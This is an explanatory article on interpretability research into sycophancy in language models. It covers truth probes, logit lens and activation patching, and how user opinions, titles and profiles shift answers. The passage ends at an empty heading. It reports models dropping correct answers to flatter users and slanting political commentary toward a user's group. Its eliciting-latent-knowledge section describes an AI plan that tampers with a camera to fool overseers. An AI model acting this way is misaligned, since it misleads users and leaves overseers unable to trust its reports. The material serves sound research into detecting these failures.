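# Whether truth representations survive when language models tailor answers to a user

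## What does it mean to read a model's own answer apart from the one it gives?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions by continuing a text piece by piece. Sycophancy is their tendency to give the answer a user appears to want, even though the same model answers correctly when someone asks it plainly. Early research compared only the answers. Later studies record the numbers a model computes while producing a sycophantic answer and look for the correct answer in them. This is part of a wider problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model's internal activity contains but its output omits.

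Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers Canberra. Another user says they are a geography teacher from Sydney and believe the capital is Sydney, then asks the same question, and the model answers Sydney. The teacher's message contains both an identity cue (their job and city) and a stated opinion (that the capital is Sydney). Most experiments use a stated opinion, with or without a biography. Some instead use pushback, where the user doubts the answer without offering another, as in "Are you sure?". In the plain run, the model processes the question alone, and in the pressured run, it processes the same question with the cue or opinion added.

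Even slight pressure from a user can make a language model less accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants with users who suggested a wrong answer but said they weren't sure. Accuracy fell by up to 27%, and LLaMA 2 had the largest drop.

### Sycophancy or ignorance

An answer key alone cannot separate a model that gave way from a model that never had the answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, put the questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to the small chat model Gemma-3-4B and met every reply with polite doubt. After the pushback, 57% of the answers were wrong. But 36 of those 57 points were questions the model had got wrong before anybody doubted it. Only 21 points were correct answers that turned incorrect. The model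 had started out correct on 52% of the questions, so its sycophancy rate is 21 out of 52, or about 40%. (The same doubt also turned 11% of the answers from wrong to right.)

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, use a looser measure. They gave seven models of around 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Before each question they put a sentence like "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models would have missed anyway, and a model choosing among four options at random would agree with the user 25% of the time.

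In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first ask a question on its own. They then repeat it with the biography of an expert user who names an answer, and keep only the cases where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer to match. They pair each case with another that has the same biography and question, but in which the user names the answer the model originally gave. By this count, the model was sycophantic on 8.5% of science and mathematics questions. The model is also larger than Wang's, so the counting rule explains only part of the gap between the two results.

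The stricter count matters for everything that follows because, if a model also answers Sydney in the plain run, there is no reason to expect it to represent Canberra as the correct answer. In that case, a readout that doesn't find Canberra is not a failure.

### What there is to read

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then assigns each token position a vector, a long list of numbers (8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B), which a stack of layers updates in sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a residual stream, the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its result. Its attention heads copy information from one token position to another. After the last layer, an output step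 turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

So any reading of a model's activity is taken at a particular layer and token position. The position matters because the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the geography teacher asks the question first and gives the opinion afterwards, the vectors at the words of the question are identical in the plain and pressured runs, so finding Canberra there would not show anything about the effect of pressure. If the opinion comes first, as in Wang's prompts, it can affect the vectors at every word of the question.

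A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model with further training, commonly on human ratings. In that case, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues analysed such comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Comparing a base model with its chat version can therefore show whether the further training changed what a readout finds.

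### Building a truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones by the activity they cause. The standard recipe comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who worked with the LLaMA-2 models. They wrote plain statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", half of them true, and ran each through the model. For the 13-billion-parameter version they recorded the residual stream at layer 15, at the full stop that ends the sentence. Then they averaged the vectors of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and subtracted:

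θ = (mean of true) − (mean of false)

The resulting vector θ is the truth direction. To score a new statement, one first centres the data so that zero lies between the two groups, then multiplies the statement's vector by θ entry by entry and adds up the products. A positive score means "true". The alternative is logistic regression, which searches for the direction that best separates the training examples.

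A small example can use vectors with two entries instead of thousands. Suppose two true statements have the vectors (2, 3) and (4, 1), and two false ones have (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The means are (3, 2) and (0, 0), so θ = (3, 2), and the midpoint to subtract is (1.5, 1). In the plain run, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has the vector (2, 2). Centred, that is (0.5, 1), and the score is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has the vector (0, 1), which centres to (−1.5, 0) and scores −4.5. The probe correctly classifies the first statement as true and the second as false.

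The teacher's opinion could disturb this in quite different ways:

| Invented case | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra minus Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain run | 3.5 | −4.5 | 8 |
| Opinion shifts both vectors by (−2, 0) | −2.5 | −10.5 | 8 |
| Opinion makes the two vectors trade places | −4.5 | 3.5 | −8 |

After the shift, the probe seems to have failed because it labels both statements false, but Canberra still scores higher than Sydney by the same amount as before. After the exchange, the probe separates the two cities just as clearly, but Sydney scores higher. Accuracy alone doesn't show that this separation remains. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore track the quantity in the last column, summed over many questions, and call it a margin. It turns negative when the false answers score higher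 overall than the true ones.

Most other studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. If three true statements score 3.5, 2 and −1, and two false ones score 0 and −4.5, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs (all but −1 against 0), so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the probe still separates true from false but ranks them in reverse. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting all pressured runs by the same amount doesn't change it, as long as plain and pressured runs are tested separately.

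What a probe detects depends on the statements used to train it. LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", so a direction that only tracks which words go together would classify ordinary statements correctly but negated ones incorrectly. In the 13-billion-parameter model at layer 12, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements was nearly at right angles to the one separating true from false negations. Training on both kinds made the probes generalise better. They also tested whether the model uses a probe's direction, θ, by adding it to the model's activity on false statements and checking whether the model then labelled them true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full success, the difference-of-means direction from the city statements scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model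 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although the two classified about equally well. A direction can therefore classify statements accurately while playing little part in the model's computation.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a system trained to predict text would have a truth direction at all. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so registering which kind of text this is helps the model predict the rest. The paper reproduces the effect in a one-layer toy model. If the direction does arise this way, its function is tied to context from the start, and it would be less surprising to see context move it.

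### Logit lens and activation patching

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. In the running example, we would apply it at the position just before the answer and track the scores of "Canberra" and "Sydney" from layer to layer.

Wang and colleagues convert the result into a decision score for multiple-choice questions, rescaling the options' values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If at some layer Sydney has 6, Canberra 4, Melbourne 2 and Perth 1, then Sydney gets 1 and Canberra gets (4 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.6. The score shows only the options' order and relative spacing, so even if four options on a single question are nearly tied, their scores still range from 0 to 1.

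Readings of a model's own answer are least reliable in its early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) is the usual reference on this.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21, but a version with a trained translation step for each layer yields interpretable results earlier. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds the lens's top guesses in early layers hard to trust. If the lens doesn't show "Canberra" at layer 10, the model may still store it there in a form the output step cannot decode.

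Neither a probe nor the lens shows whether the activity it reads affects the model's output. Activation patching tests this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activity during one run with activity saved from another, then observing the output. Marks and Tegmark used it to decide where to put their probe. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada", saved the activity from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and copied it into the Chicago run one position and layer at a time. The label moved towards TRUE when they copied activity at the city's name, at the end of the statement or at the last token of the prompt. The activity at the city's name presumably represents the city, and the activity at the last token represents the label the model is about to give, so the end of the statement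 is the likely place where the model represents whether the statement is true.

To apply patching to sycophancy, one copies a vector from the plain run into the pressured run. If the answer returns to Canberra, that vector was enough to change it. If nothing changes, *PatchLens* (2026) concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. A successful patch cannot show that the pressured run itself represented Canberra, because the patch brings Canberra in from the plain run. At the last layer, just before the answer, the patch only copies the plain run's answer.

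### Three things a readout can look for

Papers in this field use "truth", "correctness" and "sycophancy" for neighbouring quantities, and a good deal of the apparent conflict starts there.

A truth probe classifies a statement as true or false. Marks and Tegmark limit it to statements. They treat a question followed by "France" as having no truth value, and a false sentence produced on request as compliance. Just before the model answers the geography teacher, the only relevant statement in the text is the teacher's. A probe may well mark it false, but that would only rule out Sydney, leaving Canberra, Melbourne and Perth as possible answers.

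An answer probe has to identify the correct option itself, in this case Canberra out of the four. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) treats this as a separate target and finds that a direction built in the obvious way captures whether something is an answer at all more than whether it is correct. A refined direction, built from fifty labelled examples, reaches an AUROC of 0.693, which is better than the model's own output probabilities but still far from reliably identifying the correct answer.

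A sycophancy probe is trained on labels that record whether the model gave way, so it can succeed without representing the relevant facts. Genadi and colleagues trained one on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B at layer 15. It reached 99.6% accuracy under pushback, and its direction had limited overlap with known truth directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) probes the model at the token that closes its reply, after a user has made a false claim, been corrected and pushed back. By then the text already shows whether the model gave way, and the probe can use that wording. Even so, the probe did not always carry over from facts to opinions. In Gemma-3-12B it scored 0.98 on factual cases and 0.91 on opinions, but in Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.91 and 0.61.

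The names used in the papers do not always match these targets. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) describes a "sycophancy direction" that contrasts prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, at the last token of the prompt. This direction detects the user's error whether or not the model goes along with it, so it is much closer to a truth probe than to the probes of Genadi or Baez.

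### Three accounts of the wrong answer

Pandey also uses the Australian capital to illustrate a dispute over whether the model fails to distinguish the user's error from a correct belief, or detects the error and agrees anyway. In the second case, overruling, the model computes Canberra, and later components push the output to Sydney.

A model that doesn't overrule the correct answer may instead fail to retrieve it, even if it can still recognize some errors. Under non-retrieval, the teacher's opinion keeps support for Canberra from building at the position where the model forms its answer. Wang and colleagues report this kind of pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the prompt states an opinion, the logit lens at the answer position shows no strong lead for the correct option at any layer. Their title refers to truth being overridden, but the curve they describe fits non-retrieval better.

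In the relabelling account, the truth direction still works, but the answer "Sydney" has moved to its true side. Lampinen and colleagues found such reversals in Gemma 3 27B, using replayed conversations and role play instead of a teacher with an opinion. They appended "Yes" and "No" separately to each question and read the model's activity at the answer token, so they could score answers the model would not have given. Answers to questions about the conversation's topic switched sides, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were.

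Each account predicts something different for the teacher's question. "Early" here means the first layers at which the readout works at all, which Lampinen and colleagues place about a third of the way through the model.

| | Early, at the answer | Late, at the answer | At other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | Canberra leads | Logit lens gives Sydney; a trained probe may still find Canberra | The teacher's claim reads as false |
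| Non-retrieval | Canberra never leads | Sydney, with no Canberra for a probe to find | Canberra may be readable at the question without reaching the answer |
| Relabelling | Sydney already reads as true | Sydney still reads as true | Sydney reads as true wherever the topic returns; unrelated facts keep their side |

Interventions can help distinguish overruling from non-retrieval. If the model retrieves Canberra but then overrules it, disabling the components that push the answer towards Sydney should restore Canberra without copying anything from the plain run. If the model never retrieves Canberra, disabling those components should not restore it, unless they were also blocking the retrieval.

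Real data will be messier than the table, partly because averages can hide how individual questions behave. If Canberra leads on half the questions and Sydney on the other half, the mean curve is flat and looks like non-retrieval, even though no single question shows that pattern. Readouts can also fail. A truth probe at 0.5 could mean non-retrieval, or that the probe never suited this kind of prompt. Only a test of the probe in the plain run, at the same token and layer, can distinguish these explanations.

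## Do cues about who the user is change factual answers?

The model might answer Sydney because of who the geography teacher is or because of what the teacher believes. Early research did not separate these two reasons. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had a language model write short biographies of invented users that made their views fairly obvious. Each biography was followed by a question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing that had no agreed correct answer. Larger models matched the user's views more often. This showed that models tailor answers to users, but not that they give up correct ones. Ying and colleagues later reused the biographies with factual questions that had wrong answers attached, which made the format usable for testing truth probes.

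A biography that describes a user as a lifelong conservative also strongly suggests the user's opinion on taxes. To isolate the effect of identity on a model's answers, researchers need to test an opinion alone, a biography that implies no opinion, and the two together. It also matters whether the question has a correct answer. A model may be right to recommend different films to different users, but it should give all of them the same answer about the capital of Australia.

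### Opinions from beginners and experts

Wang and colleagues used MMLU questions, which have correct answers. Besides prompts that stated the user's opinion without an introduction, they tested versions in which the user introduces themselves as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert before the question. GPT-4o wrote the introductions. One presents the user as a novice who has just started high-school statistics, and another as an authority in computational linguistics who solves the field's hardest problems.

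The introductions made almost no difference. Average agreement was 63.7% for the bare opinion, 62.8% with beginners, 60.9% with intermediates and 62.3% with experts. The paper reports that the largest gap between levels within any one model was 4.4 points, but its detailed results show gaps of 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 7.2 for Pythia-6.9B. Even so, there is no sign of deference to experts. Every model except Pythia agreed with beginners as often as with experts, or slightly more often.

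Changing "I" to "they" had a much larger effect. The third-person prompt describes someone else with the same level of expertise who believes the answer is B. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model agreed with the wrong answer.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
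| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B (chat) | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (chat) | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT-6.7B (base) | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B (base) | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-7B (base) | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that models agree 13.6% more with opinions stated in the first person than in the third. This figure must be in percentage points, because agreement with experts averages 62.3% in the first person and 48.1% in the third, a difference of 14 points but a relative increase of nearly 30%. Across all three levels of expertise, the gap averages 16 points.

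The third-person columns also complicate the conclusion that expertise doesn't matter. In the four chat models, agreement was 6 to 11 points higher with a third-person expert than with a third-person beginner. In the three base models, the difference was between −6 and +2 points. Third-person expertise may matter more because anyone can type "I'm an expert", while a report about somebody else reads more like evidence. Seven models are too few to be sure that the split between chat and base models is real.

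Wang and colleagues argue that first-person claims of expertise have no effect because the models don't represent them. They took activity from the prompt at layer 32, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and projected it onto the few directions in which the prompts varied most. Then they averaged each type of prompt and compared the averages by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The similarity was 0.997 between intermediate and expert prompts, and 0.903 between beginner and expert prompts. Prompts with only an opinion pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction from expert prompts, with a similarity of −0.990. Results were similar at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

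This is weak evidence that the models ignore expertise. The prompts differ most in whether they contain a self-description, so a projection onto the main directions of variation mostly captures that difference. A smaller difference between a novice and an authority could lie in the directions the projection leaves out. The separation also doesn't predict behaviour, since opinion-only prompts and expert prompts sit at opposite ends of this space yet produce nearly the same average rate of agreement.

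### A physician's wrong answer

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a steep effect of rank on answers to questions from the US medical licensing exam. After the four options, the researchers added a hint that a first-year medical student, third-year medical student, chief medical resident or board-certified physician thinks the answer is, say, B. All four people named the same wrong option, so only the title changed.

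With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The effect shrank with each step down in rank, to almost nothing for the first-year student. In Gemma, the resident's hint changed 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68. The size of the drop in accuracy is less clear, because the paper gives a baseline of roughly 60% but also describes the test questions as ones the model gets right without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%. The order of the four hints by effect is the same with either baseline.

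Joswin and colleagues offer several reasons why they found an effect of authority and Wang and colleagues didn't. The later study used titles that are recognised positions in a hierarchy, while the introductions GPT-4o wrote for the earlier one only describe competence. The later study's experts also work in the field of the question, whereas Joswin and colleagues think the earlier study paired introductions with subjects at random. The earlier study's published description of the sampling is unclear on this point. But one of its sample users is a researcher in quantum computing, which isn't among MMLU's 57 subjects, so at least some of its experts were probably off topic.

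Their remaining explanation is the third-person wording, which the table above partly supports. Reporting the opinion as someone else's lowers agreement overall, but in chat models it increases the effect of expertise. Llama's 11-point gap is still far smaller than the gap between the physician and the first-year student, so the titles or the match with the subject presumably matter too.

The two experiments also put the opinion in different places. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested the effect of placement by moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, without changing the wording. Sycophancy rose in all five models, by 2.6 points in Llama-3.0-8B and by up to 9.9 points in the others. The later placement could make every hint in the medical experiment more persuasive, but it can't explain why the physician's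 hint works so much better than the student's, since both come after the question.

There are two reasons not to treat the medical result as evidence about tailoring answers to a user. The physician isn't the user, so the title is not an identity cue in the sense used for the geography teacher. And deferring to the physician may be sensible. A model that gets about 60% of licensing questions right could reasonably expect a certified physician to do better, and only the researchers know that this one is always wrong. The drop from physician to student is what one would expect from a model that weighs testimony by its source. (The geography teacher raises the same difficulty, because geography teachers usually do know capitals.)

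Joswin and colleagues then looked for the correct answer inside the models. They trained answer probes on the residual stream at the last token of runs without the hint, then applied them to runs with it. In Gemma, on questions where the physician's hint changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28 of 42, below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters. On questions where the hint didn't change the answer, the probes kept working. Logit lens predictions shifted to the physician's letter at layer 28 in Gemma, 17 in Llama and 29 in Qwen.

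They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer. But late in the network, the vector at the last token carries the letter the model is about to give, which is also the correct letter on questions the model gets right in the plain run. A probe trained on that vector in plain runs can learn to predict the upcoming letter. In a hinted run it would then pick the physician's letter, as the 5% accuracy suggests. Non-linear probes failed too, but they were trained on the same plain runs. Only a probe trained on hinted runs could show whether the correct answer survives there in another form.

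One of the paper's examples counts against erasure. When Gemma could write out its reasoning about a diabetic patient, it correctly concluded that urine bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the physician's option, which lists bicarbonate as raised. The relevant knowledge was still available to the model, though this is a single case that the researchers selected.

They also tried to isolate the authority signal. For each question, they subtracted the plain-run vector from the physician-run vector, at the last token and the layer where the answer changed, and added the difference back into the plain run. This switched 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference over all questions switched at most 7%. Joswin and colleagues take this to mean that there is no general "trust this person" direction, only signals tied to particular questions. But the average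 may have had little effect because some of the differences push towards A and others towards B, C or D, which would cancel out even if authority had a direction of its own.

### Political labels without an opinion

To measure the effect of identity alone, researchers need prompts that say who the user is but not what they think. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) included such prompts in a test of 13 chat models on 450 policy questions. The questions have no correct answer, so the study is about opinions rather than facts. Each model wrote a short commentary on an invented news item, for example one about stricter air-quality rules. In some runs the system prompt described the user as belonging to a group such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", from the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. In other runs the user argued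 for one side in the first person without revealing anything else about themselves. Some runs combined the two. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, then scored the commentary from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the user's group, even though the user had expressed no view on the news item. When the cue was identity, the gap between a model's average shifts for right-wing and left-wing users was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 but only 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. When the cue was a stated opinion, the gap was 10.3 for Llama and −5.2 for Kimi, which moved away from whatever the user argued. Across the models, the identity and opinion rankings had a correlation of −0.76. Testing only with stated opinions would therefore make Kimi look resistant and hide its large response to identity.

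Identity and opinion together moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects, and in most models about as much as the larger effect alone. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-wing position, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right, so they followed what they associated with the group rather than what the user had just written. The scores for combined prompts are less reliable than the others because the three judges sometimes agreed poorly on them (correlations from 0.38 to 0.76).

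Two features of the prompts probably make the identity effect larger. The "label" comes with a short profile of the group's politics and demographics. The system prompt also instructs the model to write an analysis for a user with this background, without mentioning the background. A person given those instructions might slant the commentary too. Fu and colleagues moved the cue from the system prompt to the user's message in two models, and the effect remained in both. This rules out the cue's position as the explanation, but not its content.

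The commentaries were less visibly one-sided when the user was identified only by group than when they stated an opinion. The judges marked 18% of the neutral commentaries as treating one side as the only defensible one, compared with 38% when the user stated an opinion and 30% when only their group was given. The share that left out one side's facts rose similarly, from 9% to 28% with an opinion and 20% with a group. A user who has said nothing about their views would have little reason to suspect that the answer leans their way.

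### Profiles that fit the user

Chat assistants with a memory feature often put a summary of the user before each new message. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested how such summaries affect 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. They generated 3,298 messages, each containing a claim and written to draw agreement from a particular invented person. The claims cover facts, moral questions, the user's own abilities and work, and the nature of AI. They sent each message alone, with a one-paragraph profile of the person it was written for, and with the profile of someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race.

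At baseline, models failed to challenge about 22% of the claims that called for correction. The matching profile raised this rate by 7.0 points. The mismatched profile raised it by 0.35 points, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The matching profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

On factual claims alone, adding the profile raised the failure rate from 16.6% to about 21.7%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that information about the user reduces accuracy. Unlike Ying and colleagues, the researchers did not first ask the models for the fact neutrally. But they sent the same message with and without the profile, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the increase. Some of the extra failures must be cases where the model would have objected without the profile.

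Mismatched profiles had no effect, which suggests that identity matters when it fits the rest of the message. A claim about farming might sound more credible from someone whose profile says they farm. Similarly, in the medical experiment, the expert's title belonged to the same field as the question. Because the messages were written around the profiles, the effect of the profile is hard to separate from the effect of the claim.

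Some profiles describe more than who the user is. They may say that the person finds disagreement uncomfortable or likes being shown wrong, which is partly a request to be treated a certain way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two models score each profile for how much it signals a wish for agreement. Profiles with higher scores had only a slightly larger effect (an odds ratio of 1.07 per standard deviation), so this signal is unlikely to explain most of the 7 points.

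The profile had less effect when it was further from the message. With about 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions in between, it increased failures by 3.9 points instead of 7.0. With a long conversation from the same person in between, it increased them by 1.8, possibly because the conversation already gave much of the same information. Without any profile, that kind of conversation increased failures by 1.7 points, one from a completely different person increased them by 2.2, and the technical questions lowered them by 1.5. So a long prompt alone doesn't make models more agreeable, but personal conversation has some effect even when it comes from someone other than the user.

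In all of these experiments, any prompt that pairs an identity cue with a factual question also names a wrong answer or makes a claim. On factual questions, they therefore measure how much identity adds to the effect of a stated opinion. Self-described expertise added almost nothing on MMLU, and a profile that matched the message added 5 points. The experiments don't test whether "I'm a geography teacher from Sydney" could by itself change a model's answer about the capital of Australia. The shifts caused by identity alone come from political commentary, where a model can change its answer without getting anything wrong.

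### Do models represent their users?

A user's identity can influence an answer only if the model detects it in the text and carries that information to the part of the computation that forms the answer. The usual evidence that models do this comes from probes. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's internal activity, with 94% to 98% accuracy.

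These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much the text gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that a simple classifier reaches from the wording of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. What counts is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

share covered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

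Garg trained a classifier to predict the user attributes from short sequences of words and characters in the conversations, with no access to the model. It scored between 92% and 98%, and all of the published probes for reading attributes fell within its margin of error. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, and were written so that the attribute would show, so a probe could do well by detecting telltale words. Llama-2-Chat may still have a representation of the user, but these conversations can't show whether it does.

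Other probes do pass this test. A truth probe trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations scores 0.97, while a classifier that uses only the wording scores 0.49, about chance. The probe closes (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score of 1. Wording patterns learned from the number comparisons don't help with the translations, so the probe must be using something else.

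Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, changed the data as well as the target. Using real conversations and adversarial prompts, they asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent was benign. They averaged each model's answers over several phrasings and option orders and treated the result as the model's belief about the user, whether or not it was correct.

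For comparison, they trained probes on prompts that state the attribute outright, such as a greeting followed by a sentence about the user and an unrelated task. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on prompts of the same kind (macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every category equally), but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. What a model represents after reading "I'm a woman" may therefore differ from what it represents after inferring the same thing from a conversation. Part of the drop could also come from a difference in labels. The correct label for an artificial prompt is the stated attribute, while the label for a conversation is the model's own guess, which can be wrong or unstable.

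Nearly all sycophancy experiments state the user's identity outright. A readout that detects "geography teacher" in the teacher's message might detect nothing in a conversation where the user's job is only implied by how they write.

### Readable identity and its effect on answers

A model can also represent an identity without its answers depending much on it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied Mistral-7B, a base model, as a simulator of survey respondents. The model answered opinion questions as a member of a group, rather than talking to someone from that group. To check whether groups that answer alike are also represented alike, Robbani compared the distance between groups' real survey answers with the distance between the model's activations at the last token of each group's description.

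The model's internal distances between demographic groups matched the real distances fairly well. For combinations of age and party, the correlation was around 0.6, after correcting for having picked the best of about a thousand places in the model. A single attention head in layer 11 reflected the real arrangement of groups for all six combinations of attributes tested, though only weakly for race and religion. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by only about 0.004, on a scale where its average error was 0.37. In one example, the real difference between 18–29-year-olds and 50–64-year-olds was 11 percentage points, but the model's answers differed by only 1.7.

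Robbani also used activation patching, copying the output of all 32 attention heads in layer 11 at the identity words from one group's prompt into another's. Only one of the six combinations, race and political ideology, showed an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it had one of the least accurate internal arrangements. So how well a probe can read an identity is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it.

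But the near-absence of an effect doesn't hold for every task. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked five chat models for film recommendations at the end of a conversation. The conversation contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, or had neutral remarks in their place. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, and hints that the user was White changed them in none. (A film recommendation has no correct answer either.)

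The researchers measured how far the residual stream at the last token of the request had moved from the neutral conversation, in layers that patching had identified as relevant. Larger internal differences tended to accompany larger changes in recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. This alone isn't surprising, since the model computes its recommendations from that activity. The researchers got stronger evidence by removing the direction of the difference while the model was writing, which could suppress the change. In the three models where they tried it, this worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased the stereotyping. Removing the influence of one attribute without disturbing another was less reliable.

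Holmov and colleagues also found a causal effect on refusals. Their method compresses the activity at the last token of a conversation into 128 numbers. It then trains a second map to write those numbers into a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation, so that the copy gives the same answers about the user. Editing the numbers in Llama-3.1-8B changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for random edits, but it also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Shifting the user's apparent intent from adversarial to benign reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Changing the user's apparent gender had no more effect than a random edit.

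Models can therefore hold a representation of the user that affects what they write, at least when the user's tastes or intentions bear on the response. The evidence does not yet show the same effect on factual answers. Holmov and colleagues can edit attributes of this representation, including whether the user seems to want the truth or confirmation of what they already think. Making that edit while keeping the teacher's "I believe the capital is Sydney" in the prompt would directly test whether the representation helps determine if the model answers Sydney or Canberra.

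## What did the first experiments with named characters show?

Before anyone probed a model while it was agreeing with a user, researchers tried simpler prompts in which a named character has an opinion or makes a particular kind of mistake. The character, usually called Alice or Bob, isn't the user, so the name is not an identity cue like the geography teacher's job. But these prompts pose the same problem, because they contain both a fact and somebody's belief about it, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity could pick up either one.

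### Truth or what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center posed the problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a plan. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that tampers with the camera would look good too. But to predict the misleading video accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The researchers therefore consider training a reporter, an added component that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

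People can only supply training answers for situations they understand. A reporter trained on those answers could be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into an answer, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, the two give identical answers and have identical training error. They differ only when a plan fools the people watching, which is when people need the reporter. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

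The argument shows that a readout could go wrong in this way, but not how often it would. It also applies to truth probes, because if the facts, public opinion and the speaker's beliefs agree on every training statement, a probe with a perfect score could be tracking any of them.

### Contrast-consistent search

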